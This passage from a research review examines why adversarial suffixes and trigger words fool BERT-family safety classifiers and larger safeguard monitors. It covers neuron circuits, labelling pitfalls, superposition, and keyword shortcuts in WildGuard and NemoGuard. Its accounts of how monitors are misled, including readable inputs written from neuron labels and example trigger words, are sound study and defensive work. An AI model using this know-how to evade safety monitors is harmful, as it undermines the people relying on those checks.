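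where $\varnothing$ is the empty set and $S^c$ contains every neuron outside $S$. Suppose $D$ is +3 when all neurons keep their attack values and −2 when none do. If keeping only the top 20 gives +2, their faithfulness is 0.8. If restoring only those 20 leaves $D$ at +1, their completeness score is 0.6. So the 20 neurons can produce most of the effect, yet more than half of it survives without them. A paper that reported only the first figure could call the mechanism sparse and overlook a great deal of redundancy.

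Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so 20 units on a 20-token suffix could all be one neuron.

They also select neurons on 300 sentence pairs and compute the scores on 40 others. Splitting the attacks in a similar way would test sparsity and convergence together. If neurons selected from five suffixes had high faithfulness on a sixth suffix made from different texts, the six attacks would share much of their mechanism.

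### Labelling a neuron

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually start by running the network over a large collection of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and reading the passages where it is highest. If most of the tokens with the highest activations express disappointment, they provisionally label the neuron "disappointment". *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes alternatives, such as feeding in artificial word sequences and looking for a common theme, or using the activation to predict whether a text contains a concept.

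A neuron's output vector offers evidence about what the neuron does once active. In a decoder, multiplying this vector by the final vocabulary matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses "next-token neurons", each of which predicts a particular token.

The output layer of a BERT sentiment classifier has two rows of weights, one per label. The dot product of a neuron's output vector with the difference between those rows shows which label the vector would favour if it reached [CLS] unchanged. This is a poor guide to the effect of a neuron in layer 2, because ten more layers process the vector first. Patching the neuron measures its actual effect.

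Labels from top-activating texts may also describe the wrong range of activations. Suppose ordinary reviews drive a neuron as high as 4, but the suffix drives it only to 1.5. The relevant texts are then those that activate it at around 1.5, and they may have much less in common than the top ones. If the suffix drives the neuron to 6, no ordinary review activates it as strongly, so the label is an extrapolation.

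### Testing the label

A label should allow someone to predict the neuron's activations on texts that played no part in writing it. One way to score the predictions is the share of variance they explain:

$$V=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted activation, and $\bar a$ is the mean of the true activations. Suppose a neuron labeled "praise" has activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 3 on "the", "plot", "fun", "kind" and "superb", and someone who knows only the label predicts 0, 0, 2, 1 and 2. The squared errors sum to 2 and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 8, so the label explains 75% of the variance. The error on "kind" might be a useful clue, for example if the word came from "kind of", which isn't praise.

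In an early attempt to label neurons, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%), according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Prediction doesn't show whether the neuron matters for the classifier's decision. An intervention test for a neuron that supposedly detects disappointment could go as follows:

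1. Restore the neuron at the suffix positions and check that the attack weakens.
2. Replace the suffix with ordinary words that fit the label, and check that they activate the neuron and move the logits in the same direction.
3. Hold the neuron at its control value and check that those words lose much of their effect.

People are most likely to skip the third step. Words of disappointment would lower a film review's score through many neurons, so a lower score alone doesn't confirm the label of any one neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* used a similar comparison on attention heads that work with next-token neurons. Removing a head reduced the probability of the associated token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't.

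In the ICML paper, the researchers labeled neurons by what they appeared to detect and used those labels to write human-readable adversarial examples. They report that the examples also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger. This is better evidence for the labels than a plausible list of top texts, because entirely wrong labels would be a poor guide to writing such examples. But Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that safeguard models often rely on keywords that merely correlate with the training labels, so an experienced person might find working examples by guessing keywords, without the neurons' labels. A fair comparison would give one group of writers the neurons' labels and another group labels from randomly chosen neurons.

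Simply turning a neuron up and watching the output is a weaker test. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned website, reports pushing each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and prompting the model with "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. It is unlikely that so many neurons normally represent alternative identities. A large enough push to a neuron can probably produce a striking answer even if the neuron normally does something quite different.

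### A warning from BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the same unit in BERT could appear to have several unrelated meanings, depending on which texts they used to label it. They ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. The Quora sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, several of the top sentences described somebody taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

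Someone who looked only at Quora would have had a convincing label for unit 221. The units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so unit 221 wasn't an exception.

Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating or random. This is how often both of them found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
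|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions in activation space looked as meaningful as individual neurons. A shared theme among the texts that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in vector space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also varied widely in how readily they found patterns.

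Some meanings held across collections, but far fewer than held within a single one. The researchers split the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of unit–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This pattern appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance.

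Their units were the 768 coordinates of the final [CLS] vector, not MLP neurons. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion also occurs there, but this didn't test MLP neurons either. It is therefore safer to apply their warning to the labelling method than to apply their percentages.

The illusion is especially relevant to suffixes because the same odd sentences often ranked near the top for many units. One convoluted Quora question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest took 48% of all top-ten places, although excluding them did not remove the illusion. A GCG suffix is much odder than any of these questions, so it might drive many neurons to high values without matching what any of them normally detects.

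A researcher labelling neurons in a sentiment classifier should therefore use more than film reviews. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* took its prompts from a mixture of many text collections, and the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of them. As the paper acknowledges, this wouldn't rule out the illusion for a neuron that reaches its highest values in only one kind of text. For suffixes, the test texts should also include random tokens, and suffixes from attacks the researcher didn't use for labelling.

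### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

For several years, many interpretability researchers considered single neurons a poor unit of explanation because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

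Arora and colleagues present evidence that circuits don't need such learned features. They tested the decoder Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as whether "The secretaries near the cars" continues with "have" or "has". About 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of learned features.

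Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they used the MLP's outputs. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons but not with coordinates of the output. BERT also applies GELU to each neuron separately, so the same argument applies. It may also explain why the units of Bolukbasi and colleagues looked no more meaningful than random directions, since those units were coordinates of a layer's output.

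A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that most neurons are understandable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of the decoder Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, either of which can be strong in such models.

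Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random web addresses, which turned out to be encoded text containing "pr" words, according to excerpts from the essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

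Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks its criterion for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports his concern that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, because its effect can depend on which other neurons are active.

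The share of GPT-2 XL neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on the criterion. In 2023, Cammarata's project could interpret 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference. The 1.7% matches the share of neurons for which an explanation captured more than half of the variance, which is a different requirement from having one main meaning. A neuron could have an obvious main meaning and still fail the variance test because it also activates weakly on a lot of other text. Better tools have probably helped too, but these two figures don't show how much.

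Nanda's objection is stronger for adversarial suffixes than for ordinary text. A label that covers 90% of a neuron's strong activations on normal text may be good enough for most purposes, but GCG searches through strings that rarely occur in normal text, and nothing in the search favours the neuron's main pattern. If a minor branch, such as "iy" in the example, activates the neuron more easily, the search can use that branch instead. The adversarial token would then look meaningless to a reader even though the neuron has a clear label.

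### From large decoders to small encoders

Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, BERT-base should have broader neurons than Qwen3-32B. The estimates of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B fit this idea, but the two models differ in many ways besides size. BERT's neurons are easier to label in one respect, because GELU never produces a value below about −0.17, so each neuron can be strongly active only in the positive direction.

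The percentage of all neurons that can be interpreted may matter less than it seems to, because a GCG attack doesn't use a random sample of them. The 20 neurons that carry the signal might be easy to interpret even if most of the classifier's neurons were not, or the reverse. The ICML paper's claim is about those 20 neurons, so neither side of the dispute can confirm or refute it.

The method of Arora and colleagues needs a change before it can find such neurons. They estimate each neuron's effect with RelP, a variant of attribution patching that treats attention weights as constants and so ignores any effect a neuron has by changing a key. A payload neuron that works only by drawing attention to the suffix would score zero, even though the ICML paper reports that the signal travels through those keys. Their later measurements on the original model could show that the selected set is incomplete,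 but not which neurons are missing. The exact softmax calculation that Kramár and colleagues added to attribution patching would work better for this part of the network.

A researcher could apply the prediction test unchanged by labeling the payload neurons of a fine-tuned BERT from several kinds of ordinary text, then using the labels to predict the neurons' activations on new GCG suffixes. If the labels explained 75% of the variance in activations on reviews but only 10% on suffixes, the suffixes would be activating those neurons mostly outside their normal roles.

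## Why do classifiers respond to meaningless strings at all?

A neuron's label describes what activates the neuron in ordinary text. It doesn't explain why a string of gibberish activates it too.

There are two main explanations. The feature explanation is that the string contains cues the classifier learned from its training data, although a person wouldn't count them as evidence. The blind-spot explanation is that the string produces activations that training never shaped, so the classifier's response to them reflects nothing in the data. Researchers developed both explanations mostly by studying images, and the evidence from text is less direct.

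### Useful features that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed the feature explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the attacker's most damaging change:

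$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For an adversarial suffix, it contains the strings the attacker can attach without changing the true label.

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of the sentence pairs labelled "contradiction" and in 0.1% of the others, and the two groups are the same size. Let $f$ be 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The usefulness of $f$ is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0095, which is small but positive. An attacker who adds the word to all the other pairs changes this to 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.49. The word is a non-robust feature because it predicts the right label on ordinary text and the wrong one under attack.

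To test whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, until a network put each one in a wrong class. The changes were so small that people still saw the original object. The researchers then labeled each altered photograph with its wrong class and trained a new network only on these. It classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When every photograph of a given class got the same wrong label, so that the visible objects consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the new network still reached 43.7%. The tiny changes must have carried information that also predicts the labels of unaltered photographs.

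A suffix version of this experiment would need a different string for each review. If all the reviews labelled "negative" ended in the same universal suffix, the new classifier could learn to recognize only that string.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion that Ilyas and colleagues drew from supervised training alone, and compares features across several training methods.

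### Blind spots of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes. They cite adversarial images that Preetum Nakkiran constructed. A new network trained on them learns nothing that helps it with ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs. To recognise them, the team trained four more copies of the attacked image classifier from different random seeds and scored each attack by how much it changed the copies' average output. A score near 1 means the attack changed that output about as much as swapping in an ordinary image of the target class would, while a score near 0 means it exploits a weakness of the original network alone.

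Weak attacks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the copies shared. The bugs were fragile. Crawford and colleagues designed attacks not to transfer, then applied the small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. About 86% of the images went back to their original label, whereas with ordinary attacks 95% kept the wrong label.

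Adversarial suffixes are only loosely comparable to the stronger image attacks, even though swapping a token is a large, discrete change to the input. A universal suffix could still be exploiting a bug, because the same string could trigger the same flaw in the classifier on every review.

### Overlapping features

A third proposal starts from superposition. When a network has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. If $h$ is the activation vector, $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength, the network reads feature $j$ as

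$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

Interference is the sum of the small overlaps between active features and the direction for an unrelated feature. Suppose ten suffix tokens each activate a feature unrelated to sentiment with a strength of 1, and each of these features overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for disappointment. Together they add 1.0 to the network's disappointment signal, even though the text expresses no disappointment. In ordinary reviews, few features are active at once and some of the overlaps cancel, so interference stays small. A search can pick tokens whose overlaps all have the same sign, and those tokens would look random to a reader.

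*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, but the paper is cautious about how much this explains in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In the paper's toy networks, with 100 features in 20 hidden units, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, because they had no way to change the amount of superposition.

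Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) later provided better evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They calculated the best possible attack on a toy network from the overlaps between its features, and a gradient search found almost identical attacks (cosine similarity of 0.92 or more). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

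Stevinson and colleagues also trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted much of an attack's effect on the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Both figures come from successful attacks, so attacks still worked where overlap explained little. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

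None of these experiments used text. A BERT sentiment classifier has only two labels and a final vector of 768 numbers, so its output layer can represent both labels without overlap. If overlap helps explain why the classifier responds to meaningless strings, it would have to be in earlier layers, which represent 30,000 word pieces and much else in the same 768 dimensions.

### What each explanation predicts

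| | Features from the data | Blind spots | Overlapping features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string work on separately trained models? | Yes, if they learned the same features | Rarely | Only if their features overlap in similar ways |
| Do readable inputs have the same effect? | Yes, if they contain the same cue | No reason to expect it | Yes, if they express the feature that the string imitates |
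| Do word counts in the training data predict which strings work? | Yes, for cues as simple as single words | No | Not directly |

Knowing that an attack transfers between models isn't enough to tell the first explanation from the third. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks and tested whether attacks on one worked on another. The attacks transferred only 5% of the time when the input features were unrelated, but 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way. So an attack can transfer because of the training data even if nothing in the attack itself predicts the label.

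The dependence on word counts is a stricter test, and researchers studying text could apply it early on.

### Label giveaways in language inference

Wallace and colleagues tested it in 2019 on SNLI, a language-inference collection. They searched for single words that change the verdict when placed before the second sentence of a pair. The search used two networks that predate BERT, ESIM and DA. A third, DA-ELMo, took no part in it. These are the average accuracies before and after adding each of the five strongest words:

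| True label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

To find out where the words got their power, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $y$ in the dataset:

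$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

The association score between a word and a label is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance. The trigger words ranked high for the label they pushed the classifier towards, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. Such accidental clues to the label in a dataset are called annotation artefacts.

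Wallace and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took high-ranking contradiction words straight from the list, without a search, and added them to entailment pairs. DA's accuracy on those pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The "tv" result is the most informative because "tv" can hardly change what a sentence claims, while "no" and "nobody" can.

The words rarely changed other verdicts to entailment, but this exception fits the explanation too. The researchers suspect this is because the networks predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed string can't share words with every pair.

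But word associations explained much less in reading comprehension, where a network picks the answer to a question out of a paragraph. Strings made from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the target answer without any trigger words. Some words in the successful triggers never occurred near the right kind of answer in the data. "How", for example, never appeared in the four words before an answer to a "who" question.

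These triggers still exploited a general tendency of the network. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the attack succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The network evidently selected whatever looked like the right type of answer. A learned shortcut can therefore exist without showing up in single-word counts, which makes the feature explanation harder to refute.

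### Triggers taken from BERT's own evidence

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, brought the question to BERT-base. Their method scores each attention connection by how much it contributes to the prediction. For the matrix of attention weights $A_h$ of head $h$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

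where $F$ is the model's output, $A$ contains the weights of all the heads in the layer and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. This is integrated gradients applied to attention, with all the weights growing from zero to their actual size in 20 steps.

They computed these scores for 3,000 examples and made triggers of fewer than five tokens from the words joined by the strongest connections. They then inserted the triggers into other examples at the same relative positions. For film reviews (SST-2), they excluded words with an obvious emotional meaning. MNLI and RTE are language-inference datasets, and MRPC is for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

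| Dataset and true label | No trigger | Strongest trigger | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, contradiction | 84.9% | 34.2% | 38.6% |
| MNLI, entailment | 82.9% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| MNLI, neutral | 82.0% | 34.8% | 44.5% |
| SST-2, positive | 92.8% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| SST-2, negative | 91.8% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| MRPC, same meaning | 90.3% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| MRPC, different meaning | 72.9% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
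| RTE, entailment | 72.6% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| RTE, not entailment | 65.7% | 59.5% | 61.5% |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the three individual results. For the bottom row, the paper gives an average drop of 12.31 points, but that is the sum of the three drops. The average is 4.1.

The strongest MNLI trigger for entailment consisted of "with" and "math", neither of which contradicts anything by itself. Other triggers are less clearly meaningless. One combined "floods", "ice", "Iowa" and "Florida", taken from an example whose two sentences presumably disagreed about the weather and the place. Adding conflicting place names to both sentences of another pair could create a real contradiction.

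Hao and colleagues took their triggers from ordinary examples, so their success shows that cues from the data are enough to mislead BERT. It doesn't show that a search through the whole vocabulary, such as GCG, finds the same cues. The effect also depended on the order and position of the inserted words, so word counts alone would not fully predict it.

### Later work on shortcuts in text

These experiments are now old, and few later ones address the same question about optimised strings. The closest is by Arockiaraj and colleagues, who compared their optimised trigger with the three most frequent content words from negative reviews, "bad", "much" and "characters". Accuracy on positive reviews was 38% with the frequent words and 9% with the trigger, which consisted of sentiment words. The gap is only weak evidence against an explanation based on dataset statistics, because "much" and "characters"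 are common but not distinctive of negative reviews. Words ranked by PMI would have been a fairer comparison.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that mislead text classifiers and look natural to people. Universal attacks therefore do not require gibberish, which is what one would expect if classifiers respond to cues in ordinary language. But natural and gibberish triggers could still work in different ways.

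Other researchers tried to remove non-robust features during training. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) limited how much information the classifier keeps about its input. They report much better accuracy under attack and almost no loss on clean text in SST-2, IMDB and a news collection. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) separates robust from non-robust features and also reports robustness gains in text classification and entailment. The feature explanation could account for these results, but keeping less information could also make a network less sensitive to inputs it never saw in training.

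*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examines the internals of a network that used actors' names as a shortcut for classifying film reviews. Specific attention heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the problem. An actor's name doesn't indicate whether a film is good, so the model had learned a cue without the right meaning, although names are readable text rather than meaningless strings.

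### Keyword bias in safety classifiers

Tasawong and colleagues studied shortcuts in safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion weights, far larger than BERT. They identified keywords with local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Local mutual information (LMI) is pointwise mutual information (PMI) multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together, so it favours common words. With two equally frequent labels, a word that occurs in 0.1% of examples, always with the same label, has a PMI of 0.69 and an LMI of 0.0007. A word that occurs in 20% of examples, 70% of them with that label, has a PMI of only 0.34 but an LMI of 0.047. LMI is a sensible way to find the cues behind most decisions, but it would miss a rare token that a suffix search might exploit.

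To check that the keywords matter, the researchers gave the classifiers WildGuard and NemoGuard random collections of words associated with the harmful label. The collections contained no request, yet both classifiers rejected more of them as the number of words grew, and rejected far more of them than collections of random words. Words associated with the safe label shifted verdicts toward safe.

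The researchers then examined how WildGuard performs when the mix of keywords changes. They used existing differences between WildGuard's training data and six test sets rather than editing prompts. In the training data, words associated with the safe label make up 33.0% of an average safe prompt. In the table, precision is the share of rejected prompts that were harmful, and F1 combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught.

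| Test set | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 39.9% | 56.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 58.2% | 72.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% |

WildGuard did best on the test set whose keywords most resembled its training data, and its F1 was as much as 38 points lower on the others. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the drop to the shift in keywords. The last four rows don't fit that explanation well, because precision rises as the safe-associated words become rarer. The test sets also differ in subject, difficulty and the proportion of harmful prompts, and that proportion directly affects precision. The word-collection experiment is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than this comparison.

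Finally, they tried to cancel the shortcut without retraining. They shuffled a prompt's words, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, ran WildGuard on the shuffled prompt, and subtracted a fraction of that output from the output for the original. At full strength, cancelling the effect of words associated with harmful prompts raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Cancelling the effect of words associated with safe prompts raised the share caught to 95.0% but lowered average precision to 65.1%.

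As expected of useful but non-robust features, the keywords supported many correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and subtracting them doesn't help the classifier understand the prompt any better.

Other studies suggest the problem is widespread. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions rejected harmless content much more often when it came later in the prompt. Models can evidently use position as a shortcut too, which matters for suffixes because they come at the end of the input.

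*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing lexical cues from prompts lowered the AUROC of simple classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts from language models' activations. It fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A classifier with no useful information would have an AUROC of 0.5, so these classifiers ranked the edited prompts almost exactly backwards. Those prompts may have contained cues that pointed to the wrong label, and the result understates what else the classifiers had learned.

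### From shortcuts to gibberish

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary words. The link to optimised suffixes comes from the ICML paper. Its readable inputs, which were based on neuron labels, also affected much larger safety monitors.

If the result holds up, it favours the feature explanation, because a blind spot in one small classifier would be unlikely to have a readable equivalent that also works on a much larger model. However, the abstract doesn't say how large the effect was, how many inputs failed, or whether the original suffixes also affect the larger monitors. The test would also miss any part of the attack that depends on blind spots, because neurons without a clear meaning offer no basis for writing readable inputs.

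The result also doesn't show how the gibberish activates the neurons. A neuron might detect a real cue in ordinary text, such as words expressing disappointment in reviews, while a suffix activates it through overlap with ten unrelated features. Readable text containing the cue would then work as an attack, including on other models, even though the suffix doesn't contain the cue.

Classifiers may also respond to meaningless strings because of chance correlations in their training data. Suppose 1,000 rare tokens each occur in three training reviews, and half of all reviews are negative. About 125 of those tokens will occur only in negative reviews by luck, and a classifier could learn to treat them as signs of a negative review. A suffix built from these tokens would depend on training statistics, as the feature explanation predicts, but the tokens wouldn't help classify new reviews, so they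 wouldn't be useful features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Such a suffix should work on a second classifier trained on the same reviews and fail on one trained on different reviews from the same source.

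## How consistent is the mechanism across models?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports the same two-stage circuit in all four of its BERT-family classifiers. Whether a fifth classifier would have the same circuit depends partly on what counts as the same. Two models can agree in four ways:

- The same kinds of component do the work, such as an early MLP followed by attention keys.
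- The components are at the same relative depth in the network.
- The neurons that carry the signal have matching functions, so they respond to the same text.
- The same strings change the label.

Two classifiers can use the same components at different depths, and even at the same depth they can use different neurons. For example, a 12-layer classifier and a 24-layer one might both use an MLP and then attention keys, but the first builds its payload in layer 2 (17% of the way through the network) and the second in layer 10 (42%). Two classifiers could also both build it in layer 2 with unrelated neurons, which respond to words of disappointment in one model and to negations in the other.

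Neurons that match across two models may still respond to different gibberish. Suppose each model has a neuron with an activation of 3 on words of disappointment and 0 on almost everything else, and that 10,000 of the million tokens in a test collection are such words. One of the neurons also has an activation of 3 on a rare token that occurs 100 times. The correlation between the two neurons' activations is 0.995, so any sensible test would count them as a match, but a suffix made of the rare token activates only one of them.

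Adversarial strings can also transfer between models that don't share the circuit. Wallace and colleagues used two older language-inference networks to find trigger words that also misled a third, and none of the three is a transformer.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits can correspond: by function, position, time of appearance in training, relation to other components, and geometry. Trott treats matching function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as additional support.

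### What the four classifiers have in common

The ICML result is clearer about which kinds of component are involved than about how deep in the network they are. The evidence for matching neurons across models is indirect, because the paper reports convergence between attacks rather than between models. The readable examples that also worked on NemoGuard suggest that the larger monitors respond to some of the same cues, though they may use quite different neurons.

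Those examples don't show that a gibberish suffix works on more than one classifier either, because the researchers wrote them from the neurons' labels. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT safety filters with GCG, but used a separate 20-token suffix for each prompt on each model to make the attack as strong as possible. It therefore didn't test whether the same suffix works on several models.

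### How independent are they?

All four classifiers have the circuit, but four is a small sample even if they are independent. If only 47% of BERT-style classifiers had the circuit, four random ones would all have it about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4\approx0.05$. At the 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that at least about half of such classifiers have the circuit.

The four classifiers are unlikely to be independent. BERT-family models have similar architectures and learn from overlapping text. Some share a tokeniser, so a given suffix becomes the same tokens in each. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT. Classifiers fine-tuned on the same labelled data could also learn the same accidental cues, like the keywords that Tasawong and colleagues found in larger safeguards. The abstract doesn't specify which of these the four share.

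A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the evidence. If $n$ measurements have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. For four classifiers, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.2. Nobody knows the right value for these circuits, but it wouldn't take much similarity to make four classifiers worth two.

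The circuits may be similar because the models share an architecture or because they were trained on the same safety data. A BERT fine-tuned on film reviews should have the circuit in the first case but might not in the second. Fine-tuning one pretrained model on several unrelated tasks, and several pretrained models on one task, would help separate these explanations.

### Same training, different seed

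Even classifiers trained in nearly the same way can learn different things. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the language-inference dataset MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. Their scores varied much more on parts of HANS, a dataset that tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score 50%.

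Performance was reasonably consistent across fine-tuned models in five of the six main HANS categories. The variation was concentrated in examples where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. Adversarial suffixes may exploit shortcuts too, so equal accuracy on a normal test set is not good evidence that models are equally vulnerable to them.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these 100 models. One used syntax with some success, and the other treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The paper cites later work that found nearly the same division in the models' weights, with the two groups in separate low-loss regions. Both groups could still use early MLPs and keys to process a suffix, but the neurons involved or the strings that work could differ between them.

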